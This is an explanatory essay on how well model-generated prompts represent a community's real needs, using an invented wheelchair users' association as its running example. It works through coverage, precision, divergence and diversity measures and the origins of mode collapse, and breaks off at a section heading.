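# Diversity and Stereotyping in Model-Generated Prompts Meant to Represent a Community

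## Why do people ask a model to write prompts on a community's behalf?

A model-generated prompt is a message to an AI system that a language model wrote as if a person had sent it. Developers use thousands of these messages to train and test chatbots. When the imagined senders belong to a particular group, such as wheelchair users or people just out of prison, the messages together imply what people in that group need and would ask, which is easy to overlook because nobody states it.

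A *language model* is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers trained further to answer people. A *prompt* is anything a person types to a language model. A *scenario* is the situation behind a prompt: who is asking, about what, and in what circumstances. One scenario can produce many prompts, since the same person might write briefly or at length, politely or angrily. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a chosen set of examples, typically prompts with good answers, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it answers similar prompts in a similar way. A *community* is a group of people, called its *members*, who share an identity, condition, place or practice and whom an AI system should serve.

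### From rules to prompts

Some communities now write their own rules for chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public input into AI, built a tool for this. In CIP's *Community Models*, members propose principles and vote on one another's, and a principle is kept only if every opinion cluster in the group supports it. Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and people re-entering society after long prison terms all finished the process. The former prisoners wanted the AI always to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer, a need that CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed. Rules this specific seem hard to write, because people quickly agree on "be respectful" but have much more trouble agreeing on what a respectful answer looks like.

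The running example from here on is an invented association of wheelchair users that has written twelve rules for a chatbot. One rule reads, "When equipment fails, give practical steps before sympathy." Another reads, "Treat the person as the authority on their own body and chair." Members might agree on a dozen rules like these in a few evenings, but testing and most fine-tuning also require messages to which the rules apply. The association's developer therefore uses a *generator*, a language model instructed to invent scenarios under each rule and write the prompts. A model answers the prompts, and a judge, usually also a model, compares each answer with the rule. The developer uses the verdicts either to calculate a test score or to choose which answers to train on.

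*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applied the testing version to 118 rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models. For a rule about being "rationally optimistic", the generator proposed a scenario in which a student has failed an exam and wants encouragement, then wrote messages the student might send. It did this over several rounds, and a judge scored each attempt from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule, spread evenly across those scores, for a total of 2,360. Sixteen models answered the prompts, and judge models marked whether each answer followed the rule.

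In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained chatbot personalities, starting from about ten handwritten statements of character for each. They wrote several prompts by hand for each statement and had a model extend them into a longer, more varied list. A "teacher" model then answered the prompts with the statements in its context, while a "student" model answered without them. Training made the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers and less likely to produce its own. At this stage, the student learns about the statements only through the answers to those particular prompts.

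Large developers work this way too. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including conversations where the constitution might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

The wheelchair users need 2,400 prompts partly for statistical reasons. At Ahmed and colleagues' rate they would get 240, or 20 for each of their twelve rules. If a model actually follows a rule 80% of the time, a test with 20 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 200 prompts per rule, the margin falls below 6 points. The prompts also need to cover a range of situations. "When equipment fails" includes a flat tyre on the way to work, a dead battery abroad and an insurer who won't pay for a new cushion, and a model trained only on prompts about flat tyres may learn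 a rule that applies only to tyres.

However, the margin-of-error calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what members would ask, and generated prompts instead reflect what the generator tends to write.

### The situation nobody generated

The association's generator might produce the prompt "How do I cope with inaccessible buildings?", which gives no particular person, building or reason to go in. Any competent chatbot will answer it with a list of tips (call ahead, ask about a ramp, know the law) and break none of the twelve rules. The generator might also produce "The repair shop has had my chair for three weeks and won't give me a date. The loaner doesn't fit through my bathroom door. What can I actually make them do?" An answer to this prompt can fail by opening with two paragraphs of condolence, suggesting a restful week at home, or getting the shop's obligations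 wrong.

The repair-shop prompt is invented but plausible. Smith (2026), reporting from Boston, met a man who had been waiting since February for a repair to a wobbly wheel, and found that long waits were common across the United States. *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality*, an engineering study, reports that roughly 45 to 63% of wheelchairs in use need a repair or fail within six months. It also cites a report from the US veterans' health service in which about 40% of repairs took more than a month, and one repair to a caster (the small front wheel) took 210 days. Neither source has data on what wheelchair users type to chatbots, but it would be strange if a set of prompts written on their behalf never mentioned a broken chair.

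Suppose the generator writes such a set anyway. The answering model never receives a repair question, so the judge never reads a bad answer to one, and the score comes out clean. Some notation makes the size of the problem plain. Let $p_i$ be the share of members' real messages that come from scenario $i$, $q_i$ the share of generated prompts that do, and $a_i$ how often the model follows the rules there. Members experience

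$$\sum_i p_i a_i \quad \text{while the test reports} \quad \sum_i q_i a_i.$$

When $q_i$ is zero, the model's performance in that scenario, $a_i$, doesn't affect the reported score. Suppose equipment trouble makes up a quarter of members' messages but none of the generated prompts, and the model follows the rules 30% of the time there and 90% elsewhere. The model then follows the rules for 75% of members' messages, but the test score is 90%, and adding more prompts from the same generator won't change it.

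Mistakes later in the pipeline at least leave a prompt, an answer and a verdict to inspect. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that nearly every model scored badly on a rule about preventing imminent harm. When they read the judges' explanations, they found that judges had marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule's wording asked for disclaimers and generic advice. They also checked a small random sample of prompts by hand for quality and realism. This kind of check can remove bad prompts, but a sample can't include a scenario that the generated set lacks.

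Training is more forgiving than testing, since models generalise. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that documents about Claude's constitution, and even fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved Claude's behaviour on tests that looked nothing like them. A chatbot might well apply "practical steps before sympathy" to a repair shop without ever having met one in training. (The same post calls the quality and diversity of training data crucial, so this is no licence for a thin set.)

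An earlier experiment suggests the same. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and CIP had roughly 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules, including one that asked for answers "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The researchers trained a model on the public's rules using Anthropic's existing harmful prompts, which they also used for a comparison model with company-written rules. Even so, the public's model showed less bias than the comparison model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which the researchers tentatively credit to the public's emphasis on accessibility. They concede that prompts tailored to the public's rules might have worked better. They also never tested directly whether the model followed each rule, so nobody knows how it would have handled a question from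 someone whose wheelchair was in pieces. A model may generalise to situations missing from its training, but confirming this requires testing it on them.

### Repetitive, stereotyped, unrealistic

Critics of generated prompts often group several complaints together. In *NodeSyn*, for example, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in a single sentence that such data may be biased, inaccurate and lacking in diversity. These warnings are correct, but a set of prompts can have any one of these faults without the others, and each needs a different fix.

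A *repetitive* set has too few scenarios for its size. If 60 of the association's 240 prompts concern a restaurant with a step at the door, members may find each one realistic, but 59 of them are redundant. Deleting near-duplicates helps, provided the software recognises a repeated scenario when the wording differs.

A *stereotyped* set of prompts for wheelchair users ties them to a few features that outsiders associate with wheelchairs and leaves out the rest of their lives. Every prompt in the set may be different. One person asks about ramps, another about a stranger who grabbed the handles of the chair, and others about pain, pity, adaptive sports and accessible hotels. None of these prompts misrepresents wheelchair users, but nobody in the set is disputing a phone bill, writing a toast for a sister's wedding or asking for help with a spreadsheet. Deleting duplicates doesn't fix this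 because there are none, and approving prompts one at a time doesn't either because the fault is in the set as a whole.

An *unrealistic* prompt is one that no member of the community would send. The circumstances may be impossible, as in a question about charging the battery of a manual wheelchair, or the voice may be wrong, as in "As a wheelchair-bound individual, I am seeking guidance on navigating my daily challenges." A set full of such prompts can still be very diverse. A reader who knows the life being described can spot these prompts one by one, but outsiders often can't. hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) lists unsafe uses for synthetic data, including cases where nobody can verify that samples are realistic and cases involving under-represented groups, whose context, values or challenges a model may misrepresent.

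The distinction matters when someone claims that a set of prompts is diverse. *Prompt Commons* (2025) started with 443 prompts about city life from people in Montréal, whom the researchers reached through disability advocates, immigrant support groups and other local organisations. Paraphrasing and "scenario expansion" turned these into 3,317 prompts. A measure of vocabulary variety rose from 7.53 to 8.39 bits, and the average prompt grew from about 23 words to 32. These figures describe wording, and a paraphrase of a prompt about benches is still about benches, so a separate measure is needed to show how many new situations the expansion added.

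### The case for generation

People usually ask a model to write a community's prompts because it is cheaper than having members write them all. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue that human writers are expensive and slow while a model can produce data continuously, and that model-made data now rivals or beats human work on many specialised reasoning tasks. Their argument about cost is sound, but their argument about quality applies poorly to community prompts. One can check a chain of reasoning for consistency, but a consistent prompt may still describe a situation no wheelchair user has ever been in.

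Writing the prompts can be a small part of the cost of getting them from people. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) paid fifteen workers in India 10 rupees a question to write about 50 health questions each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. All 810 questions came to about 8,100 rupees, or less than 100 US dollars. The expense was in finding native speakers, training them, reviewing the questions and sending some back for revision. The five health charities that advised the project were keen to help, but they had little capacity for work as intensive as writing questions and answers and could spare only a few hours for interviews. The wheelchair users' association, with perhaps one part-time employee, would be in the same position. Without generated prompts, such a group may realistically have none.

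Privacy is a stronger reason than money. The most faithful prompts are the ones members have already sent, but those contain details of their lives, whereas a model can write prompts about invented people. Two of the charities shared real questions from their chatbots, with users' consent, and the researchers had to remove personal details before anyone could work with them. That may not be enough in a small community, where a rare model of chair, a town and a three-week wait could identify someone to every other member. The risk is greater for the former prisoners in CIP's project, because exposure could threaten their parole. The group wanted somewhere safe to ask questions because therapists employed by parole departments can relay what they hear to parole agents.

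Writing prompts can also be emotionally demanding for community members. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers asked people about their own experience as part of a task that involved labelling possibly hateful posts. Several participants disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status, and the researchers recommend treating this emotional labour as a burden on workers. Writing about a repair shop is milder than reading hate speech, but someone who has to write thirty prompts about being stranded will revisit the times it happened, usually for very little pay.

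Prompts written by people aren't guaranteed to represent a community faithfully either. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, collect evidence that data workers under heavy workloads and strict quality rules put what they think the client expects ahead of their own views. They also warn that "participation" can become a polite name for cheap labour from marginalised groups. They propose giving communities more power over the system, which generating prompts with a model does not do.

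A generator can also go beyond the perspectives of the people who volunteer to write prompts. Rashid and colleagues note that handwritten test questions may reflect the limited perspectives of the people who write them. An association's most active members, for example, are unlikely to be its most isolated. Their system builds a detailed tree of topics, finds published documents on each, and writes prompts from them. On medical advice and self-harm, these prompts made leading models fail up to five times as often as human-written ones did. This is good evidence that generated prompts can expose faults that handwritten ones miss. It is weaker evidence about communities, because the human questions came from published test sets and a prompt that often makes models fail may not be one that anybody would send.

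## How can one tell whether generated prompts cover what members face?

Only prompts that members wrote can settle whether anybody would send a generated one. A collection of them is a *reference set*, and the comparison begins by sorting both sets into the same kinds of situation. Suppose the wheelchair users' association gathers 60 prompts from members while its developer generates 240, and the sorting gives these imaginary figures:

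| Kind of situation | Members' 60 prompts | 240 generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 25% | 0% |
| Paperwork | 20% | 0% |
| Access and travel | 15% | 70% |
| Work | 15% | 10% |
| Health | 10% | 20% |
| Family | 10% | 0% |
| Hobbies | 5% | 0% |

Every generated prompt is plausible, so *precision*, the share of generated prompts that match situations members have, is 100%. *Coverage*, the share of members' situations that the generated set contains, is only 40%. The set includes three of the seven kinds of situation, and those three make up 15%, 15% and 10% of what members ask.

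With $p_i$ and $q_i$ again standing for the members' and the generated shares, now of each kind $i$, the two measures are

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{i:\,q_i>0} p_i \qquad \text{precision} = \sum_{i:\,p_i>0} q_i.$$

Both measures come from research on image generators, where coverage is called recall. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, separated the two because two very different generators of handwritten digits had similar results on a popular single-number score. One drew realistic digits but left some out, and the other seemed to draw all ten, but badly. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) argues for a simpler yes-or-no test of whether each item falls within the range of the other set. The formulas above also use a yes-or-no test, which makes coverage easy to inflate. One repair prompt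 among the 240 would raise it from 40% to 65%, so a developer should require a minimum number of prompts, perhaps ten, before counting a kind as covered.

The answer also depends on where the list of kinds comes from. A developer who drew up the list from the generated prompts would find three kinds and report perfect coverage. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, avoided this when they tested questions for a university chatbot in Warsaw. They had 322 questions from a student survey and 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the faculty's documents. Two people who knew the faculty sorted the students' questions by the task behind each one and settled the list of kinds before they looked at the generated questions.

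Deciding how finely to divide the list is harder. Thirty prompts about flat tyres would count as covering a broad heading like "Repairs", even if none involved a repair shop that won't give a date. Narrower headings would reveal this gap, but each would contain fewer member prompts, and one or two prompts give a poor estimate of how often members face a situation.

### Every kind, or the right mix?

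Kucia and Gawlik's generator covered most kinds of question that students asked, but got the proportions badly wrong. Its questions fell into 17 categories, compared with 18 for the students' questions. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, while questions about thesis procedures were about five times as common in the generated set. None of the generated questions were about the academic calendar, which made up 7.5% of the students' questions.

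Generating more questions would hardly have helped. Random subsets of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the categories that the full set of 1,851 covered. The remaining questions mostly covered more documents.

A set of prompts can *span* members' situations, with some prompts of every kind, or *match* them, with each kind in the proportion members send it. Matching is the right aim for measuring an average, such as how often the chatbot follows the association's rules for its members, or for judging which of two chatbots would serve them better overall. Spanning is the right aim for finding failures, since a rare situation can be the one where a bad answer does the most harm. It's usually the better aim for training too, because a model needs some examples of a situation more than it needs them in exact proportion.

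In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a tension between making test sets reflect how people actually ask, messy phrasing included, and including enough high-risk prompts for the results to be meaningful. They combine questions from places where people ask them, prompts that experts write to probe situations ordinary questions rarely reach, and generated prompts to fill the gaps.

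The tension over proportions is milder than it looks, because a developer can reweight a spanning set afterwards. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about populations of imagined people. Suppose the chatbot follows the rules 80% of the time in every kind. If the association's 240 prompts copy members' proportions, hobbies get 12 of them, and the 95% margin of error for hobbies is 23 percentage points. If each kind gets about 34 prompts instead, that margin falls to 13 points. The developer can still calculate the average that members would experience by weighting each kind's score by $p_i$. The margin on that average is 5.5 points, only slightly more than the 5.1 points for the proportional set.

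The weights are rough, though. If 25% of 60 member prompts are about repairs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 36%. Reweighting also can't make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the generated set. It therefore makes sense for the association to cover every kind first and weight them later.

### Putting a number on the mismatch

Coverage ignores proportions once a kind is present. Several other measures take them into account, and the simplest is the *total variation distance*:

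$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common, and in the example it is 0.65. The generated set's share of access and travel prompts is 55 percentage points too high and its share of health prompts is 10 points too high, so the developer would have to replace 65% of the set, or 156 prompts, to match members' proportions. Sajjadi and colleagues link this distance to their own method, which replaces separate figures for precision and coverage with a curve of possible trade-offs between them. In the example, the curve's extremes are the 100% precision and 40% coverage calculated above, and at its midpoint both equal 1 − 0.65, or 35%.

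Total variation treats all excesses and shortfalls alike. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the shares as ratios, and it gives a different answer depending on which set comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $P$ is the mix of members' prompts and $Q$ is the mix of generated ones. The first version, forward KL, detects poor coverage. It averages over members' prompts, so it grows when members often ask about something the generator rarely writes about. In the example it is infinite because no generated prompts cover repairs, paperwork, family or hobbies, so the calculation divides by zero.

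Backward KL averages over generated prompts. It detects poor precision because it grows when the generator often writes something that members rarely ask. In the example it is 1.70 bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms), nearly all of it from access and travel, which is almost five times as common in the generated set as among members. So backward KL can be well above zero even when every prompt is realistic. It would also be infinite if a few prompts were about how to charge a manual wheelchair, which no member asks about.

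The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* avoids the infinities. It compares each set with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$, which contains every kind that either set contains:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

JS divergence runs from 0 to 1 when measured in bits. The example scores 0.46, and Kucia and Gawlik's generated questions scored 0.203 against the students'. The score rises both when a set misses members' situations and when it invents others. Because JS is symmetric, the number alone doesn't show which of these happened.

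An infinite forward KL is hard to use. A generator that missed only hobbies would get the same score as one that wrote about nothing except ramps. The zero itself may also be an accident, since a generator that writes a repair prompt once in a thousand tries will often produce none in 240. The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which adds a small constant $b$ to the count for every kind before calculating shares. For $k$ kinds and $n$ prompts, a count of $c$ becomes a share of

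$$\frac{c+b}{n+kb}.$$

In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested several versions on simulated data and suggest $b = \tfrac12$ as a rule of thumb. The generated share for repairs then becomes 0.5/243.5, or about 0.2%, and forward KL is 3.5 bits. This score is finite but somewhat arbitrary, since $b = 1$ would give 2.9 bits. With $b = \tfrac12$ and 2,400 generated prompts in the same proportions, it would be 5.4 bits, because a kind that doesn't appear in 2,400 prompts is probably rarer than one that doesn't appear in 240. Two forward KL scores are comparable only if the constant, the number of kinds and the set sizes are the same.

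### Twenty-four simulated users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) applied these divergences on a much larger scale. The study tested 24 *user simulators*, language models that play the person in a conversation with a chatbot. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges between people and chatbots. The sample included 5,000 conversations in which people wanted working code and 5,000 in which they wanted a piece of writing.

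For each real conversation, a model summarised the person's goal. The researchers gave that goal to a simulator, which then held its own conversation with a chatbot. They also told the simulator that people make typos, dislike typing and reveal information bit by bit.

The researchers then had a model describe how the person or simulator behaved in each conversation, using six facets. Four covered the whole conversation: how the user made requests, responded to answers and supplied context, and what tone and style they used. The other two classified individual messages by function, such as informing, rejecting or thanking, using two established labelling schemes. The descriptions left out the subject matter. Software converted each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then grouped the embeddings into 500 clusters. The shares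 of real and simulated conversations in each cluster gave $P$ and $Q$ respectively.

To check whether the clusters found by software meant anything to people, the researchers showed 15 graduate students sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 87% of the time. Varying the number of clusters between 50 and 2,000 barely changed the ranking of the simulators.

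Every simulator was far from real users. On writing, GPT-5.4 had a Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence of 0.479 from the real conversations, compared with 0.020 between the real conversations and those of other real people with similar goals.

| JS divergence from real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
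| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

These scores appear to use natural logarithms, so their maximum would be 0.693 instead of 1. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to write like a user, came closest on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Larger models didn't always come closer, since Llama's 8-billion-parameter model did better than its 70-billion-parameter one on coding and about the same on writing.

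The comparison between real users matters because two samples never agree exactly, even when they come from the same source. By a standard approximation, chance alone produces a JS divergence of about

$$\frac{k-1}{8}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

in natural logarithms, for $k$ kinds and samples of $n$ and $m$. With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations on each side, that is 0.025, so the real users differed from one another by about as much as random samples would. For the association's seven kinds, with 60 and 240 prompts, chance accounts for roughly 0.02 bits of the 0.46. It couldn't borrow the 500 clusters, however. Sixty member prompts would leave at least 440 of them without a single member.

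Forward and backward KL were nearly equal for most simulators (0.482 and 0.489 for GPT-5.4 on writing), which suggests that simulators missed some real behaviour and invented some. The KL figures are less trustworthy than the JS figures. Without smoothing, JS can be at most a quarter of the sum of the two KLs, but here it is about half of that sum, presumably because smoothing lowered the KLs.

A developer can learn more from looking inside the clusters than from either score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coding simulations lacked terse, businesslike messages and flat orders, and had too many greetings and thanks and too much general friendliness. Across simulators, the requests and the way context was supplied were fairly close to those of real users, but style and what individual messages did differed more.

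Mixing two simulators helped only when they behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored 0.226 on coding, a little better than either alone, but adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to gemma-4-31B-it, which behaves similarly, worsened the score. Many simulators resembled one another, with 30% of pairs scoring below 0.10, so switching to another company's model may not add much variety.

The measured gap depended heavily on what the researchers compared. When they clustered the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.248 to 0.054 on coding, which nearly hid the gap, and from 0.479 to 0.282 on writing, where the gap was still obvious. This is probably because each simulated conversation had the same goal as a real one, so the two shared a topic and much of its vocabulary.

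The shared goals also limit what the study can show about coverage. The researchers gave every simulator a real person's reason for writing, so the results show how simulated users behave once they have a topic. The association's generator has to choose its own topics, and the study doesn't test whether a model doing so would come up with a three-week wait at a repair shop. Kucia and Gawlik's study comes closer because their generator chose what to ask, although it chose from documents rather than from a person's experience. To adapt Mehri and colleagues' method, the association would need to change the descriptions so that they record who is asking, about what and in what circumstances, and leave out tone.

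### Diversity scores that need no reference set

Collecting members' prompts takes effort, so developers often report a score they can calculate from the generated set alone. One such score, *self-BLEU*, measures how many short word sequences each prompt shares with the others and averages the results, so a low score means varied wording. Average pairwise embedding distance measures variety in meaning by averaging the distance between the embeddings of every pair of prompts.

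The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many truly different items a set contains. The user first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical prompts and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities between all $n$ prompts form a matrix $K$, and the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big),$$

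where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$ (numbers that describe how the similarities group together). If all 60 prompts in a set are identical, the score is 1, and if all are unrelated, it is 60. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated groups doubles the score. Average distance doesn't have this property. It flattens out as variety grows, so a set with eight groups looks hardly different from one with sixteen.

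The Vendi score is a good measure of variety, but a set of prompts can score well on it and still miss most of what members face. Friedman and Dieng prove that when prompts of different kinds have zero similarity, the set's score is the effective number of kinds multiplied by the geometric average of the scores within each kind. A set with few kinds can therefore score well if its prompts vary enough within each kind. The members' seven kinds, in their actual proportions, count as 6.3 effective kinds, and the generator's three count as 2.2.

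Suppose we take 60 prompts from each set. Members' prompts of the same kind may be quite alike, since many people want to know how long a repair will take, so suppose each kind counts as 5 different prompts on average. The generator is instructed to be varied and puts each imagined person in a different museum, airport or restaurant, so suppose each of its kinds counts as 20. The members' set then scores about 32 and the generated set about 45. The generated set gets the better score even though it misses 60% of members' questions, and it would probably do better on self-BLEU and average embedding distance for the same reason.

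In Warsaw, Kucia and Gawlik calculated how unevenly generated questions and students' questions were spread over their categories, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (all in one category). The generated questions scored 0.37 and the students' 0.59. The generated set is more diverse by this measure, but the students' questions are uneven partly because students repeatedly ask about the timetable.

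Diversity scores can also rise when a set includes things that don't belong in it. Sajjadi and colleagues took a reference set with five classes of image and built test sets with one to ten classes. The Inception Score, which evaluates images without a reference set, generally kept rising as they added the last five classes, none of which were in the reference set. Prompts about problems that no wheelchair user has could raise the association's diversity score in the same way.

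Scores based on wording measure coverage even less directly. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared generated and human-written prompts mostly by how repetitive they were, for instance by how much a file of prompts shrinks when compressed (repetitive text shrinks more). They say that diversity of content is hard to measure automatically and leave it for future work.

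A low Vendi score is still a useful warning, although a high one shows only that the set isn't repetitive. If prompts of different kinds are unrelated, a set that contains each kind in the same proportion as members' prompts must score at least 6.3, so a generated set that scores 4 can't match those proportions. The calculation takes minutes and is worth running before asking members for their time.

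### What the reference set itself lacks

Sixty prompts won't contain everything that members face either. Pillutla and colleagues discuss this problem under the name of *missing mass*, the total probability of everything that a sample happens not to include. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives its size from the sample alone:

$$\text{share of future prompts of unseen kinds} \approx \frac{\text{number of prompts that are the only one of their kind}}{\text{number of prompts}}.$$

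If 9 of the 60 member prompts are each the only one of their kind, about 9/60, or 15%, of further prompts will be of kinds that the reference set lacks. This estimate comes from removing each prompt in turn and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 59. For nine prompts it doesn't, so each of those would have been a new kind if it had arrived last. The share of such prompts in the set is a reasonable guess at the share of new kinds among further prompts.

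The seven broad kinds in the table are too coarse for this estimate. Even hobbies contains three prompts, so no prompt is the only one of its kind and the estimate is zero. A zero here means only that the next prompt will probably fit under one of the seven headings. The association finds the nine single prompts only when it uses finer kinds, such as a loaner chair that doesn't fit the bathroom or an insurer that refuses a cushion. The estimate is also rough with so few prompts, and a 95% margin of error would be at least 9 points either way.

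Even so, it changes how to read the other measures. A generated set that matched every kind in the reference set would still miss roughly 15% of what members ask, unless it happened to contain some of the unseen kinds. Precision should be read with similar caution. Suppose 30 of the 240 generated prompts, or 12.5%, match nothing that the 60 members wrote. They may be unrealistic, but about 15% of new prompts from real members would match nothing either. Someone who knows how members live should therefore read those 30 before the developer deletes them, because some may be the most valuable in the set.

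The association can also use the estimate to decide when to stop collecting prompts. If it gathers 60 more and only 6 of the 120 are now the only one of their kind, the expected share of further prompts that will be of a new kind has dropped to 5%, and another round may not be worth members' time.

The estimate assumes that the prompts are independent. In Kucia and Gawlik's survey, 89 students supplied the 322 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that questions from the same person aren't fully independent. If a member sends three prompts about one broken joystick, a case that should count once counts three times, which makes the reference set look more complete than it is. Taking one prompt from each member avoids this. The estimate also assumes that future prompts will come from the same sort of people as the first 60, so if the association's request never reached anyone in a nursing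 home, the 15% leaves out nursing home residents' questions too.

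## Why do models keep writing the same few prompts?

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) analyzed 20,000 stories collected from four models with requests as simple as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories, a character called Elias in more than a quarter, and at least one of 11 words in 88%. Someone who asked for a single story would probably have been satisfied with it, because the repetition shows only across many stories. Researchers call this problem *mode collapse*, in which a model returns a few high-probability outputs although many others would be valid.

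A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next position. The early tokens narrow what the rest of the prompt can be about. After "As a wheelchair user, how do I find an accessible", the next word will probably be "hotel" or "restaurant", and the prompt is very unlikely to end up being about a phone bill. When the association's developer calls the generator 240 times with the same instruction, every call starts from the same probabilities. If the openings that lead to access and travel have a combined probability of 70%, about 168 of the prompts will be about those topics, even if every call works correctly.

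*Model collapse*, a different problem with a similar name, develops over several rounds of training, when developers train each new model on the previous model's output. A situation that makes up 1% of the first model's output has a 9% chance of being absent from a sample of 240. If it is absent, the next model gets no examples of it, and later rounds can't bring it back. Lingo and Chhajer (2026) distinguish the two problems in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* because a generator can repeat itself within one job, without any retraining.

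### Raters who like familiar text

A *base model*, which has only been trained to continue text, produces fairly varied output. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, usually in stages. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the ones they prefer.

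Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the comparisons. Psychologists have found that people like text better when it is familiar and easy to process. Raters with this *typicality bias* will reward an ordinary answer over an unusual one of the same quality. The researchers write the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

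Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the base model's probability of writing it, which stands in for familiarity. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much familiarity sways the raters, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every answer to a request. Preference training looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that earn a high average reward without straying too far from the base model:

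$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the base model, and a small one lets it chase reward. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

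Now substitute the biased reward. The noise cancels because it is the same for every answer, and the familiarity term becomes $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. Combining it with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

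When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. That is the usual case with invented prompts, since a prompt about a phone bill is as good as one about a ramp. What remains is the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1, which makes large ones larger and small ones smaller:

| Prompt about | Base model | Trained, α = β | Trained, α = 5β |
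|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 50% | 65.8% | 95.2% |
| Health | 30% | 23.7% | 4.4% |
| Work | 20% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

The ratio between two options is raised to the same power, so the rarest situations become rarer by the largest factor. If the base model writes one repair prompt for every 50 access prompts, the trained model with α = β writes one for every 2,500.

To check whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, both ± 0.07. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. The estimates also can't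 be used directly in the exponent, because they depend on the rating scale and on probabilities per token, whereas the derivation uses the probability of a whole answer.

### Collapse without biased raters

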